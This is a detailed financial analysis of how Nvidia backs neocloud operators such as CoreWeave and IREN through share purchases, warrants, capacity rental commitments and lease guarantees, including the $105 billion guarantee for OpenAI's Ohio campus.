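For IREN, the right is cheap if it works. Spread over 600,000 GPUs, $845 million comes to about $1,400 each, or less than 2% of the $80,500 that Goldman Sachs assumes for a Rubin chip. The right is probably not Nvidia's main reason for the partnership, because 600,000 Rubin chips would cost about $48 billion at Goldman's price, many times what Nvidia could expect to make on the shares. Capacity's *Nvidia takes $2.1bn stake option in IREN* (2026) notes that an option also appeals to Nvidia because it ties up less money in the near term than buying a stake outright.

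Meanwhile, IREN has had to find its construction money elsewhere. In August, it counted $14 billion in existing cash, committed loans for GPUs and advance payments from customers. Some customers were prepaying about half the cost of the GPUs they would use. That money is far more useful to a company in the middle of building than a right that Nvidia may exercise in 2031.

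## Buying shares outright in CoreWeave and other operators

Unlike IREN, CoreWeave got cash from Nvidia immediately. On January 26, 2026, about three months before the IREN deal, the two companies announced that Nvidia had bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's Class A shares at $87.20 each. Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA* gives the number of shares as 22,935,780. The sale was a private placement of new shares, so the money went to CoreWeave and not to other investors.

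CoreWeave (2026) announced the purchase alongside a plan to build more than 5 GW of AI data centers by 2030. But the announcement did not tie the cash to a particular site or chip order, so under the published terms CoreWeave could spend it on land, equipment, wages or interest.

### What $2 billion can pay for

Nvidia's $2 billion covers less than 1% of the $225 billion to $300 billion that 5 GW would cost. It would pay for 33 to 44 MW of finished data center, including the chips. If CoreWeave spent it only on sites and buildings, it would cover roughly 130 MW, based on Foxconn's estimate, which leaves about $15 billion per gigawatt for everything except the computers.

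CoreWeave could also use the money as a down payment on chips. If lenders covered the usual 70 to 80 percent of the price, it could buy $6.7 billion to $10 billion worth. This is the most favorable case, because it assumes that CoreWeave can borrow all the rest and already has buildings with power.

Selling shares also let CoreWeave avoid paying more interest. Its unsecured bonds yield around 10%, so borrowing $2 billion that way would cost about $200 million a year, and CoreWeave would eventually have to repay the principal, whereas it never has to repay Nvidia for the shares. But CoreWeave was recently paying $640 million a quarter in interest on its existing debt, so the $2 billion would cover only about nine months of those payments.

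### The collaboration framework

Along with the share sale, the companies agreed on what they call a collaboration framework, which mostly lists things they "intend to" do. CoreWeave warned investors that the further agreements the framework depends on "may not be completed or may contain different terms".

Under the framework, CoreWeave will develop and operate the new data centers using Nvidia's technology. Its target of more than 5 GW by 2030 is worded more firmly than IREN's, which is up to 5 GW "over time". However, CoreWeave did not break the total down by year or site, and the companies announced no penalty for missing the target.

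The companies also want to use Nvidia's financial strength to help CoreWeave secure land, power and building shells sooner. They did not explain how. Nvidia could guarantee CoreWeave's rent, promise to rent some of the capacity, or sign a lease itself and hand it over later, and it does each of these for at least one customer.

In the first six months, this part of the framework had no visible effect on Nvidia's lease guarantees for neoclouds. The maximum Nvidia could owe under them stayed at about $3.5 billion from January to July (NVIDIA, 2026). New guarantees may have replaced older ones that shrank as tenants paid their rent. But the older ones shrink over five to seven years, so any new ones were probably worth a few hundred million dollars at most.

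The guarantees then grew to $118 billion in the October quarter, including $105 billion for a single project in Ohio, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*. The remaining $13 billion is more than three times the July figure for neoclouds, though the total doesn't show whether CoreWeave benefited.

Under the same framework, Nvidia will test CoreWeave's SUNK software, which schedules jobs across large groups of GPUs, and Mission Control, which CoreWeave uses to run and monitor its machines. The companies hope to include both in Nvidia's reference architectures, the blueprints it offers to other cloud companies and to enterprises. CoreWeave could then earn money from data centers it does not own, including those of its competitors. The companies did not announce a date or revenue-sharing terms.

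CoreWeave also agreed to adopt several generations of Nvidia products early, including the Rubin platform, Vera CPUs and BlueField storage systems. This helps Nvidia sell more than GPUs to each site and lets CoreWeave offer customers new equipment early.

By November, Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin systems to CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). So CoreWeave was among the first buyers but did not have exclusive access. Google and Microsoft buy enough chips to get new ones early without selling Nvidia any shares.

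### How much of CoreWeave Nvidia owns

News outlets report conflicting figures for Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave. Some also count a separate $6.3 billion order for CoreWeave's computing services as an investment, although it gave Nvidia no shares. The mistake is easy to make because Nvidia also owned 6.3% of CoreWeave before the January purchase.

Nvidia's new stake depends on how many shares CoreWeave had before the sale. If that number is N, in millions, the stake is:

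(0.063 × N + 22.9) / (N + 22.9)

Nvidia's stake right after the purchase would be 11.4% if the company had 400 million existing shares and 10.4% if it had 500 million. The difference is small because Nvidia's original 6.3% represents more shares when the total is larger, which partly offsets the smaller effect of the new ones. A reasonable estimate is therefore 10 to 12 percent, which makes Nvidia a major shareholder but does not give it control.

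Careful reports can give different figures for Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave because the company has more than one class of shares. Nvidia's percentage of the Class A shares is higher than its percentage of the whole company. Its stake, as a percentage of the company, also falls whenever CoreWeave issues shares to other investors.

Nvidia may also have sold some of its shares in these operators. It raised $7.2 billion by selling equity securities in the six months to July, nearly all of it after April, compared with $70 million a year earlier. The cash flow statement does not list the companies whose shares Nvidia sold.

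### Cash shares compared with IREN's warrant

Nvidia has used both cash purchases and warrants with its suppliers as well as with neoclouds. In 2026 it invested $2 billion in Coherent, which makes lasers and optical materials, as TechSpot reports. Coherent is expected to supply lasers for Nvidia's data-center systems. The Corning deal combined a cash payment with a warrant. Here are the terms of four of Nvidia's 2026 deals with publicly traded companies:

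| Company | Announced | Cash from Nvidia at the start | What Nvidia got | Capacity in the plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave (neocloud) | January 26 | $2 billion | 22.9 million shares | More than 5 GW by 2030 |
| Coherent (supplier) | 2026 | $2 billion | An equity stake | None |
| Corning (supplier) | May 6 | $500 million | Pre-funded warrant on 3 million shares, plus a right to buy up to 15 million at $180 | None |
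| IREN (neocloud) | May 7 | None for the share right | Right to buy up to 30 million shares at $70 | Up to 5 GW, no date |

CoreWeave and IREN announced plans of about the same size. Nvidia paid $2 billion for CoreWeave shares in January and may pay about the same for IREN shares, but IREN might not receive the money until 2031, if at all.

The two deals also expose Nvidia to very different risks. Suppose each company's share price changes by the same percentage after its deal, starting from $87.20 for CoreWeave and $56.85 for IREN. If IREN's right has fully vested, Nvidia's gains and losses are:

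| Change in share price | CoreWeave shares | IREN right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls by half | −$1.0 billion | $0 |
| No change | $0 | $0 |
| Rises by half | +$1.0 billion | +$0.46 billion |
| Doubles | +$2.0 billion | +$1.31 billion |

Nvidia gives up some of the gain with IREN in exchange for having no cash at risk. With CoreWeave, it could lose the full $2 billion, because shareholders are paid only after lenders when a company fails. Nvidia's cash therefore gives CoreWeave's lenders slightly more protection.

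The deal immediately diluted CoreWeave's other shareholders. Based on the same range of share counts, Nvidia's new shares made up 4.4% to 5.4% of the enlarged company. The other shareholders will have sold part of the company too cheaply if CoreWeave does very well, but if it does badly, CoreWeave still has the $2 billion and Nvidia has overpaid. IREN's shareholders have no such protection. CoreWeave's deal is much more useful for a company that has to pay for buildings and chips now.

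Some of the warrants in Nvidia's accounts come from deals unlike IREN's. NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that by late April, before the IREN deal, Nvidia already held $9.2 billion of warrants and convertible preferred stock (shares the holder can exchange for common stock) in public companies. Nvidia counts these holdings among its investments, but it lists the warrants it received in the following quarter, including IREN's, separately as derivatives.

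### The stake within Nvidia's portfolio

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on equity securities in the nine months to October 25, nearly 12 times the figure for the same period of 2025, according to Osmonbekov. The $2 billion for CoreWeave is only 3.4% of that total. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion in the half-year to July 26, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and another $15.7 billion in the following three months.

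Most of the money went to private companies. In the half-year to July, Nvidia added a net $31.0 billion to its holdings in them, which leaves roughly $11.4 billion for public companies. CoreWeave, Coherent and Corning account for $4.5 billion of this, assuming Nvidia paid for all three within the period. Nvidia can therefore have spent at most about $7 billion on shares in other publicly traded neoclouds, and probably spent less because it was also investing in suppliers. A similar limit can't be calculated for private neoclouds because Nvidia reports them together with its other private investments.

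In its October-quarter commentary, Nvidia said its equity investments were "focused on frontier labs, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies". Frontier labs develop the most advanced AI models, and Nvidia has invested in two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. Infrastructure financiers help pay for data centers. In July, Nvidia had $3.3 billion invested in these firms under the equity method, so it records a share of their profits and losses as its own.

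Nvidia also invested outside the AI cloud and data-center business. In October 2025, it announced plans to invest $1 billion in Nokia to support work on mobile networks, and TechSpot later put the value of Nvidia's Nokia holdings at $2.2 billion.

The balance sheet shows how quickly the portfolio has grown:

| Date in 2026 | Publicly traded shares | Other holdings, mostly in private companies | Total |
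| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 25 | $12.9 billion | $22.3 billion | $35.1 billion |
| April 26 | $30.2 billion | $43.4 billion | $73.6 billion |
| October 25 | $44.2 billion | $65.5 billion | $109.7 billion |

The October figures come from webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026). Nvidia's own July total of $99 billion does not quite match the table because it appears to include $5.0 billion of public shares that Nvidia listed under other assets, since it could not freely sell them until as late as December 2027. Without those shares, the July total would be about $94 billion. Either way, equity investments made up nearly a third of Nvidia's total assets in July.

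Nvidia could not sell much of the rest quickly either. In July, short-term lock-up agreements temporarily barred it from selling $36.9 billion of its public holdings. If AI share prices fell sharply, Nvidia would have to keep many of its shares through at least part of the fall.

New purchases explain most of the growth since January, but rising prices helped. In the quarter to April, Nvidia recorded $15.9 billion of net gains on equity securities, or 23% of its profit before tax. In the October quarter, the net gain was only $1.8 billion, after a $1 billion loss on private holdings. These gains and losses are separate from Nvidia's chip sales, but they can change its reported profit substantially from quarter to quarter.

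A fall in the value of the private holdings may take longer to appear in Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia revalues its public shares at the market price every quarter, but it carries private ones mainly at cost and adjusts them when it sees a new transaction in similar securities or decides they have lost value. A private company that avoids raising money in a bad year can therefore stay on Nvidia's books at an old price.

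James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed" because a slowdown in AI spending would hurt both its chip sales and its investments. With CoreWeave, Nvidia's chip sales are a much larger exposure than its shares. Nvidia's whole stake after the January purchase was worth roughly $4.2 billion to $4.7 billion at $87.20 a share. If CoreWeave built one gigawatt less than planned, Nvidia could lose up to $40 billion of revenue, based on its own estimate of what it earns from a Vera Rubin site.

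The portfolio is large enough to be a serious risk in itself. If it fell to half its October value, Nvidia would lose about $55 billion, most of the $65.3 billion it earned that quarter. Nvidia could survive that, but the loss would probably come just as its customers were cutting orders.

### Further commitments

As of July, Nvidia had also committed to $25 billion of equity investments that it had not yet made. It expected to pay $18 billion by the end of January 2027, $3 billion in the following fiscal year and $2 billion in each of the two years after that. The recipients are AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies. CoreWeave and IREN do not fit that description because they are publicly traded, but a private neocloud could.

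The commitments depend on contingencies, so Nvidia may not pay the full amount. Some of the $15.7 billion it spent in the October quarter probably went toward them. Nvidia separately listed a $1 billion equity forward contract in July. Unlike a warrant, a forward commits both sides to trade shares later on agreed terms.

Kress has been cautious about putting more money into customers. On the November earnings call, she said Nvidia was willing to help finance selected customers' data centers, but it took "a lot of work" to decide which investments were right. She was more enthusiastic about funding suppliers that are trying to increase production, calling this "a very great use of our capital". Nvidia has a direct interest in their success, since its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in that quarter.

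Kress also called returning money to shareholders a "super top priority". Nvidia spent $61.2 billion on its own shares in the nine months to October, slightly more than it spent on other companies' shares. Kisner expects her to continue Huang's investment strategy with "a little more conservatism". Nvidia could easily afford another $2 billion purchase like the one in January, since it earned that much in less than three days at its October-quarter rate. But Kress's comments suggest that the next such investment is more likely to go to a supplier than to a neocloud.

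## Renting capacity back from neoclouds

Nvidia has also committed to buy, through April 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave's other customers do not take. It placed this order, worth an initial $6.3 billion, in September 2025, four months before the $2 billion share purchase.

The order is small for CoreWeave. Spread evenly, it comes to just under $1 billion a year, or about 9% of the company's revenue at its recent rate. It is also unlikely to cost Nvidia much soon, because almost all of CoreWeave's revenue comes from long-term contracts, which leave it little capacity to sell. The order would matter if a large customer defaulted, or once the big contracts expire and the Nvidia chips being rented back are several years old.

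In 2026 Nvidia made similar promises to other neoclouds, but asked for part of their revenue in return. The announced CoreWeave terms included no revenue share, although Nvidia already owned CoreWeave stock and would gain if the company did well.

### Nvidia's own computing and its support for neoclouds

Nvidia also rents a lot of computing for its own use. These rentals are easy to confuse with its support for neoclouds, because in both cases Nvidia signs a multi-year contract with a cloud company. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia reports them separately and gives the year in which each payment could fall due:

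| Fiscal year | Cloud service agreements (Nvidia's own research) | AI cloud agreements (support for neoclouds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027, from late July | $3 billion | — |
| 2028 | $8 billion | $6 billion |
| 2029 | $7 billion | $8 billion |
| 2030 | $6 billion | $7 billion |
| 2031 | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| 2032 and later | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| Total | $29 billion | $36 billion |

The cloud service agreements are ordinary purchases of computing, which Nvidia uses to develop its self-driving software and its open AI models, including the Nemotron language models and the GR00T models for robots. In *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, Peddie quotes a statement in which Kress groups these agreements with Nvidia's leases on its own data centers as infrastructure for research and development. Nvidia does not name the suppliers, which may include hyperscalers as well as neoclouds.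 A neocloud that wins one of these contracts gets a customer with excellent credit.

Nvidia lists the AI cloud agreements under a different heading, with other arrangements that help "select customers" secure sites and capacity. Almost none of the $36 billion is due before fiscal 2028 begins on February 1, 2027, probably because the neoclouds have not finished building the capacity.

### How an AI cloud agreement works

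The agreements follow roughly the same steps:

1. The neocloud buys Nvidia's systems, mostly with borrowed money.
2. Nvidia commits to rent part of the site's capacity for several years on take-or-pay terms.
3. If another customer offers a better rate, the neocloud can take capacity away from Nvidia and sell it to that customer. Nvidia cannot refuse.
4. Nvidia's remaining commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity. It also shrinks when Nvidia uses the capacity for its own research.
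5. If the deal meets certain criteria, which Nvidia has not published, the neocloud pays Nvidia a share of the revenue from those other customers.

Lenders want to see Nvidia's commitment to rent capacity before they pay for a neocloud's chips, so in practice the purchase and the commitment go together. Fortune (2026) describes the guaranteed minimum as the part of the deal that satisfies the banks.

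The neocloud's right to take the capacity back is unusual. Under a normal take-or-pay contract, a customer that agreed to pay $4 an hour can keep using the chips at that price even if the market rate doubles, which is much of the reason to sign a long contract. In an AI cloud agreement, Nvidia gives up this benefit and still has to pay if the market falls.

This also makes the $36 billion closer to a ceiling on Nvidia's spending than a forecast of it. Kress said on the August earnings call that customers were fully using Nvidia's chips in every cloud it serves. If that lasts, neoclouds will sell most of the capacity to other customers and Nvidia will pay for little of it.

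Changes in the total will be hard to interpret, though. It would fall if start-ups rented the capacity, which would be good for Nvidia, but also if nobody else wanted it and Nvidia paid for it each month.

### The floor under the rental price

Suppose Nvidia has committed to rent a chip for c dollars an hour and other customers would pay m dollars. The neocloud will take the better offer, so before any revenue share it earns:

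max(m, c)

That equals m + max(c − m, 0), the market rate plus a top-up whenever the market rate is below Nvidia's. The top-up is a put option, which gives neoclouds the right to sell computing to Nvidia at a fixed price. IREN also gave Nvidia an option, the right to buy IREN shares at a fixed price.

Nvidia has not published the rates it pays or the percentage it collects. For illustration, assume a committed rate of $4 an hour, which is about the mid-2026 price of a six-year rental of a GB300 chip, and assume that Nvidia gets a quarter of any revenue above $4:

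| Market rate per hour | Who rents the chip | Neocloud earns before revenue share | Nvidia's share | Neocloud keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $6.00 | Another customer | $6.00 | $0.50 | $5.50 |
| $4.00 | Either | $4.00 | $0 | $4.00 |
| $2.50 | Nvidia | $4.00 | $0 | $4.00 |
| No other customer | Nvidia | $4.00 | $0 | $4.00 |

If the market price rises to $6 an hour, Nvidia rents nothing and collects 50 cents an hour. Each chip that the neocloud rents to someone else for a year also reduces Nvidia's commitment by about $35,000.

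If the market price falls to $2.50, Nvidia still pays $4 for an hour of computing. It loses $1.50 if it has work for the chip, and the full $4 if it does not. The neocloud earns $4 either way, so it is protected from both low prices and empty data centers. The commitment probably does not protect the neocloud from its own delays, since Nvidia presumably owes rent only on capacity that works.

On these figures, the revenue share covers the expected cost of the floor only if Nvidia is fairly optimistic about market rates. If the market rate could only be $6 or $2.50, and Nvidia could always use the chips, it would break even at a 75% chance of $6.

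But Nvidia earns a profit on the chips. Its gross margin was 75% in the July quarter, so it would make a gross profit of roughly $60,000 on a Rubin chip at the $80,500 price that Goldman Sachs assumes. Overpaying by $1.50 an hour for six years would cost about $79,000, more than that profit. This is a rough comparison, because the $4 rate is for an older chip and the market price is unlikely to stay the same for six years. Still, it suggests that a long slump could turn a profitable sale into a loss if Nvidia guaranteed every chip it sold.

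Nvidia avoids much of this risk by committing to only part of each site. Take a site with 1,000 chips where Nvidia has promised to rent 400 at $4 an hour each. The lender can count on $1,600 an hour, provided the site is working. Now suppose the market price falls to $2.50 and other customers want only 500 chips. The neocloud will serve them from the other 600 chips and leave the 400 to Nvidia. It earns $2,850 an hour, compared with $1,250 without the agreement. Nvidia's overpayment, spread over all 1,000 chips, is now about $32,000 per chip over six years, roughly half the gross profit.

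Nvidia's revenue share depends on whether the floor applies to each chip or to the whole site, which the company has not made clear. In August Kress described the share as a portion of the neocloud's revenue "earned above that floor". If the floor applies to each chip, as in the table, Nvidia would collect $200 an hour from the 400 chips at a market rate of $6. If it applies to the whole site, Nvidia would get a quarter of all revenue above $1,600 an hour, which comes to $1,100 an hour with all 1,000 chips rented at $6. A site-wide floor would make the agreements a much better deal for Nvidia, though the real percentage would presumably be lower in that case.

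Kress said the revenue share could bring in billions of dollars over the medium to long term. At its October-quarter rate, Nvidia takes in a billion dollars of revenue about every 19 hours, so for now selling hardware is a much stronger reason to sign these agreements.

### Whether capacity can go back to Nvidia

The formula holds for every hour of the contract only if the neocloud can return capacity to Nvidia after taking it away. Nvidia has not said whether neoclouds can do this. For example, a neocloud with a six-year commitment at $4 might rent the chip to a start-up at $6 for the first two years, then find that the market price has dropped to $2.50 for the remaining four.

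If Nvidia has to take the chip back, the neocloud earns an average of $4.67 an hour before any revenue share. If the neocloud lost Nvidia's commitment for good when it chose the start-up, it averages $3.67, less than the $4 it would have earned by renting to Nvidia for all six years. A cautious neocloud in that position would turn away short-term customers, even ones offering a much higher price.

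It is more likely that capacity can return to Nvidia's commitment after another customer's contract ends. A Network World article on SemiAnalysis's research describes Nvidia's backing as a way for neoclouds to accept customers who want only one to three years. The backing would be of little use for that purpose if it ended with the first such customer. Nvidia also says its commitment shrinks as other customers *use* the capacity, which suggests that the years they have not booked remain covered.

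### How large the commitments have become

In October 2025, Nvidia reported a single total of $26 billion for its multi-year cloud commitments. By July 2026, the two categories added up to $65 billion, two and a half times as much. These commitments grew much faster than Nvidia's quarterly revenue, which rose 69% over the same nine months, from $57.0 billion to $96.2 billion.

Most of the increase went to supporting neoclouds. If the $26 billion was all for Nvidia's own research, those research commitments grew by only $3 billion, and the AI cloud agreements account for the other $36 billion. But the October total probably included the CoreWeave order, which Nvidia had signed a month earlier. If Nvidia later counted that order among its AI cloud agreements, its own research commitments grew by about $9 billion and its support for neoclouds by about $30 billion, which is still three-quarters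 of the increase.

The agreements still cover only a small part of the neocloud industry. Nvidia's largest annual commitment under them is $8 billion, in fiscal 2029. At the price per megawatt in IREN's contract with Nvidia, that would rent about 700 MW, less than a tenth of the 8 GW that Kress expected neoclouds to have by the end of 2026. Nvidia could afford the full $8 billion, which is about 11 days of profit at its October-quarter rate.

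The press reports much larger totals. The best known comes from a headline in The Information, *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, breaks that total down into $164.5 billion of guarantees and commitments and more than $7 billion of direct investment. The $164.5 billion matches the sum of three items in Nvidia's July-quarter filing: the $36 billion of AI cloud agreements, $20 billion of data center leases that Nvidia expects to pass on to other companies, and $108.5 billion of lease guarantees.

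But $105 billion of those guarantees supports a campus for OpenAI, which is not a neocloud. Without that $105 billion, the total is about $67 billion, and the AI cloud agreements make up more than half of it. The lower figure is still a maximum, because it assumes Nvidia has to pay every commitment in full.

The total may grow more slowly from here if Nvidia is as selective about financing customers as Kress suggested in November. But she also said that Nvidia was not retreating from this kind of support, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Parekh reports that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell 15 to 20 percent in one week in October. Falling share prices do not trigger Nvidia's commitments, but they make it harder for neoclouds to raise equity, so more of them may ask Nvidia for help as it becomes more selective.

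### Which kind of contract IREN has

Nvidia has not said how it classifies its $3.4 billion contract with IREN. It is most likely a cloud service agreement, meaning that Nvidia wants the computing for its own research. This inference rests mainly on Davis Polk's description of the GPU services as "dedicated". IREN has also not announced a revenue share or a right to sell the capacity to someone else, and it would have had good reason to tell investors about such a right.

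Other facts about the contract do little to show which of the two categories it belongs to. IREN is buying Nvidia chips to fulfill it, as a neocloud does under an AI cloud agreement, but IREN would need Nvidia chips to serve almost any customer. The early 2027 start date is also consistent with both categories.

The classification could be worth a lot to IREN because its prices have been rising. If the contract's 60 MW includes cooling and other equipment, the right to take the chips back would let IREN earn roughly $100 million to $300 million more a year, before any revenue share, by renting them to someone else at its August prices. Under an ordinary cloud service agreement, Nvidia keeps the chips at the agreed price even if IREN's prices rise.

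If prices fall, the classification matters much less to IREN, because Nvidia owes the rent under either kind of contract. It would matter more to Nvidia, which would have planned how to use the chips under one kind of contract but would have to find a use for them under the other.

If IREN sells this capacity to another customer after the chips start running, the guess is probably wrong.

### Whether Nvidia needs the computing

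Nvidia probably needs most of the $29 billion of computing it is renting for research. Its operating expenses rose 10% in the July quarter, which Kress attributed mainly to computing costs and to pay and benefits. Nvidia expected operating expenses of about $9.2 billion in the October quarter, a rate of about $37 billion a year. The $8 billion due under cloud service agreements in fiscal 2028 would be a little over a fifth of that.

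At $4 an hour, $8 billion would rent about 230,000 chips for a year, more than the 150,000 that IREN hoped to be running for all its customers at the end of 2026. That is a lot for a company that mainly sells chips, but Nvidia is also training its own large models, which customers use. Amazon has agreed to offer Nvidia's Nemotron models on its cloud. Nvidia's research spending was already growing before most of these commitments began, reaching $13.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025, 41% more than a year earlier.

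Nvidia can need the computing and also want to help the supplier. It could rent from the hyperscalers or run more of this research in its own data centers, for which it has signed $25 billion of leases that have yet to start. When it picks a neocloud instead, it gets useful computing and gives that neocloud a contract to show lenders. The IREN deal may well have served both purposes.

The AI cloud agreements, by contrast, let neoclouds take capacity away from Nvidia when another customer offers more. That will tend to happen when chips are scarce and replacements are expensive, so Nvidia would not accept these terms if it needed the capacity. No research group could plan a long training run on such terms. Nvidia also says the agreements are meant to give start-ups, enterprises and governments access to its systems.

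Nvidia might be able to use some of the capacity if the neoclouds' other customers disappeared. Its cloud service agreements decline from $8 billion in fiscal 2028 to $7 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion in the next three years. If its research needs stayed at $8 billion a year, it would need another $7 billion of computing over those three years. It has also committed $21 billion to AI cloud agreements over the same period, so its research could use about a third of that capacity. If its needs doubled to $16 billion a year, it could use all of it through fiscal 2031.

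Such growth is plausible while AI is booming, but Nvidia would have to pay for the largest amount of unwanted capacity in a slump, when its chip sales would be falling and it would have less money for research. Even the capacity it could use would cost more than the market rate. Renting the rest to other companies would be difficult because Nvidia does not own a cloud, as Kress pointed out in August, and it would need to find customers among those the neoclouds had just failed to attract.

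## Guaranteeing leases and bringing in outside investors

An AI cloud agreement helps a neocloud pay for its computers, but the landlord who builds its data center also has to borrow, usually against the rent. Nvidia guarantees the lease when the landlord's lenders do not trust the neocloud to pay.

Suppose a developer wants to build a 100 MW data center for a new neocloud. Based on Foxconn's estimate, it will cost about $1.5 billion, excluding the computers. The developer borrows $1.2 billion for 15 years and plans to repay the loan from the rent. If lenders can rely only on the neocloud's promise to pay rent, they might charge 10%, the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, and the loan payments would be about $158 million a year. Many lenders would refuse to make that loan. At 5.9%, the rate CoreWeave paid when a Meta contract backed its loan, the payments would be about $123 million a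 year.

If Nvidia guarantees a neocloud's rent, the lenders can accept a tenant they would otherwise reject, because they lose money only if the neocloud and Nvidia both fail to pay. Nvidia provides no cash upfront. The neocloud is just as likely to run out of money as before, but Nvidia now bears much of the cost if it does.

### The guarantees for neoclouds

Nvidia's maximum exposure under its neocloud guarantees was $3.5 billion in July 2026. The tenants had put $712 million in escrow, about a fifth of that amount. According to Nvidia's July-quarter filing, the maximum falls as the tenants pay their landlords over terms of five to seven years. If the payments are even, they come to $500 million to $700 million a year, and the escrow would cover 12 to 17 months of them.

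Five to seven years is short for a data center lease. Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner, for example, has an initial term of ten years. So Nvidia's guarantees probably cover only the early years of many leases, when a neocloud has the least history of paying its bills. After that, the lenders have to rely on the tenant or the value of the building.

Nvidia accounts for these guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone else pays a debt. It considered their fair value insignificant in July, so it evidently expected to pay very little. It had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). But the lack of payments is weak evidence that the risk is low, because chips were scarce throughout the period and neoclouds had little trouble finding customers.

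By October, Nvidia's guarantees outside Ohio had grown to about $13 billion. EconoTimes had earlier reported that Nvidia was considering billions of dollars in credit backing for Nscale's data center for Anthropic. That deal could explain part of the $9.5 billion increase.

### Leases that Nvidia plans to hand over

Nvidia has also signed $20 billion of data center leases in its own name that it expects to reassign to other companies. The leases run for about 15 years and should start in fiscal 2028 or 2029, if the builders finish on time. The total excludes the $25 billion of leases for Nvidia's own use.

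Nvidia is the tenant on these leases, so the landlord does not need a guarantee. Nvidia can also reserve a site before finding a company to use it, which is useful when powered buildings are scarce.

Renting these buildings is riskier for Nvidia in one respect than guaranteeing a lease, because a guarantor pays only if the tenant defaults, whereas Nvidia will owe rent from the start unless someone else has taken the buildings over. The rent averages about $1.3 billion a year, which Nvidia can easily afford. Only $3 billion of the total falls due before fiscal 2032, so Nvidia has some time to find other tenants.

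Nvidia's risk may continue after it hands over a lease. The original tenant normally remains liable if the new one stops paying, unless the landlord agrees to release it. Without a release, Nvidia would in effect become the new tenant's guarantor.

### The Ohio campus

In August 2026, Nvidia signed guarantees for OpenAI, capped at $105 billion, to support the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio. The guarantees were 30 times as large as all of Nvidia's neocloud guarantees in July. The campus developer is SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

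SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers, and an OpenAI affiliate will lease them for 20 years. SB Energy and SoftBank will build at least 10 GW of new power generation to support 8 GW of IT load, the power that reaches the computers, according to Nvidia's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026). News reports that give the campus's size as 8 GW or 10 GW are therefore both right. The two companies will also invest at least $4.2 billion in the regional grid.

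Nvidia's guarantees cover only the first 4.25 GW of IT load. The company has an option to support roughly 3.8 GW more in phases, but it can decline for any reason.

SB Energy will build the first 4.25 GW in nine phases. Nvidia expects it to complete the first phase in fiscal 2029, which is almost the same as calendar 2028. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) also gives 2028 as the expected date for the first 800 MW. Nine equal phases would be about 470 MW each, so either the first phase is unusually large or SB Energy plans to finish more than one by then.

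Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease it covers begins. In November, Kress said OpenAI gets the support only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, Technopolis News reported. SB Energy and its lenders therefore still bear the risk that construction runs late or over budget, but the lenders know that Nvidia will back the rent on each finished phase.

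In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI infrastructure, with limited exceptions, which mostly shuts out rival chipmakers. At Nvidia's figure of $40 billion per gigawatt, filling 4.25 GW with Vera Rubin systems would bring in $170 billion of revenue. At its July-quarter margin, about $127 billion of that would be gross profit, which is more than the maximum Nvidia could owe. The leases should also outlast several generations of chips, so Nvidia could sell replacements to the same site. However, OpenAI could default before buying all these chips.

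Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion in the company some months earlier. OpenAI therefore owns part of its landlord, and so will Nvidia, which guarantees the rent. Unlike the guarantees, the investment gives SB Energy cash, though $1.5 billion would pay for only about 2% of the buildings and power for the first 4.25 GW.

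### What Nvidia would owe if OpenAI stopped paying

It is unclear what the guarantees cover. Dina (2026) wrote in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that they protect the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent. But Nvidia told investors that certain tenant defaults trigger its obligation to pay, and that its guarantees are limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments".

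The contract itself, which Nvidia attached to its July-quarter filing, helps to explain the difference. It is a residual value guaranty, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*. It sets a guaranteed minimum value for the project, made up of data center, power and transmission costs, and defines a "covered loss amount". Guarantees of this type usually work as follows:

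1. The tenant defaults.
2. The landlord works out what the property is still worth, often by finding a new tenant.
3. If that is less than the guaranteed minimum, the guarantor pays the difference.

Suppose Nvidia's contract works this way, a phase has a guaranteed value of $10 billion, and OpenAI defaults. If a new tenant's payments are worth $7 billion, Nvidia owes $3 billion. If nobody wants the building, Nvidia could owe the full $10 billion. Dina is therefore right that the value of the buildings matters, but Nvidia is still exposed to OpenAI because OpenAI's default triggers the guarantee.

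The contract also sets a discount rate for calculations about the landlord's equity and return. This suggests that the formula accounts for SB Energy's own investment as well as its lenders' money.

Including transmission costs makes sense because the grid upgrades must be finished before the campus can use the power. A project affiliate will promise the grid operator that the upgrades will be completed. If OpenAI later withdrew, money already spent on power lines would be hard to recover.

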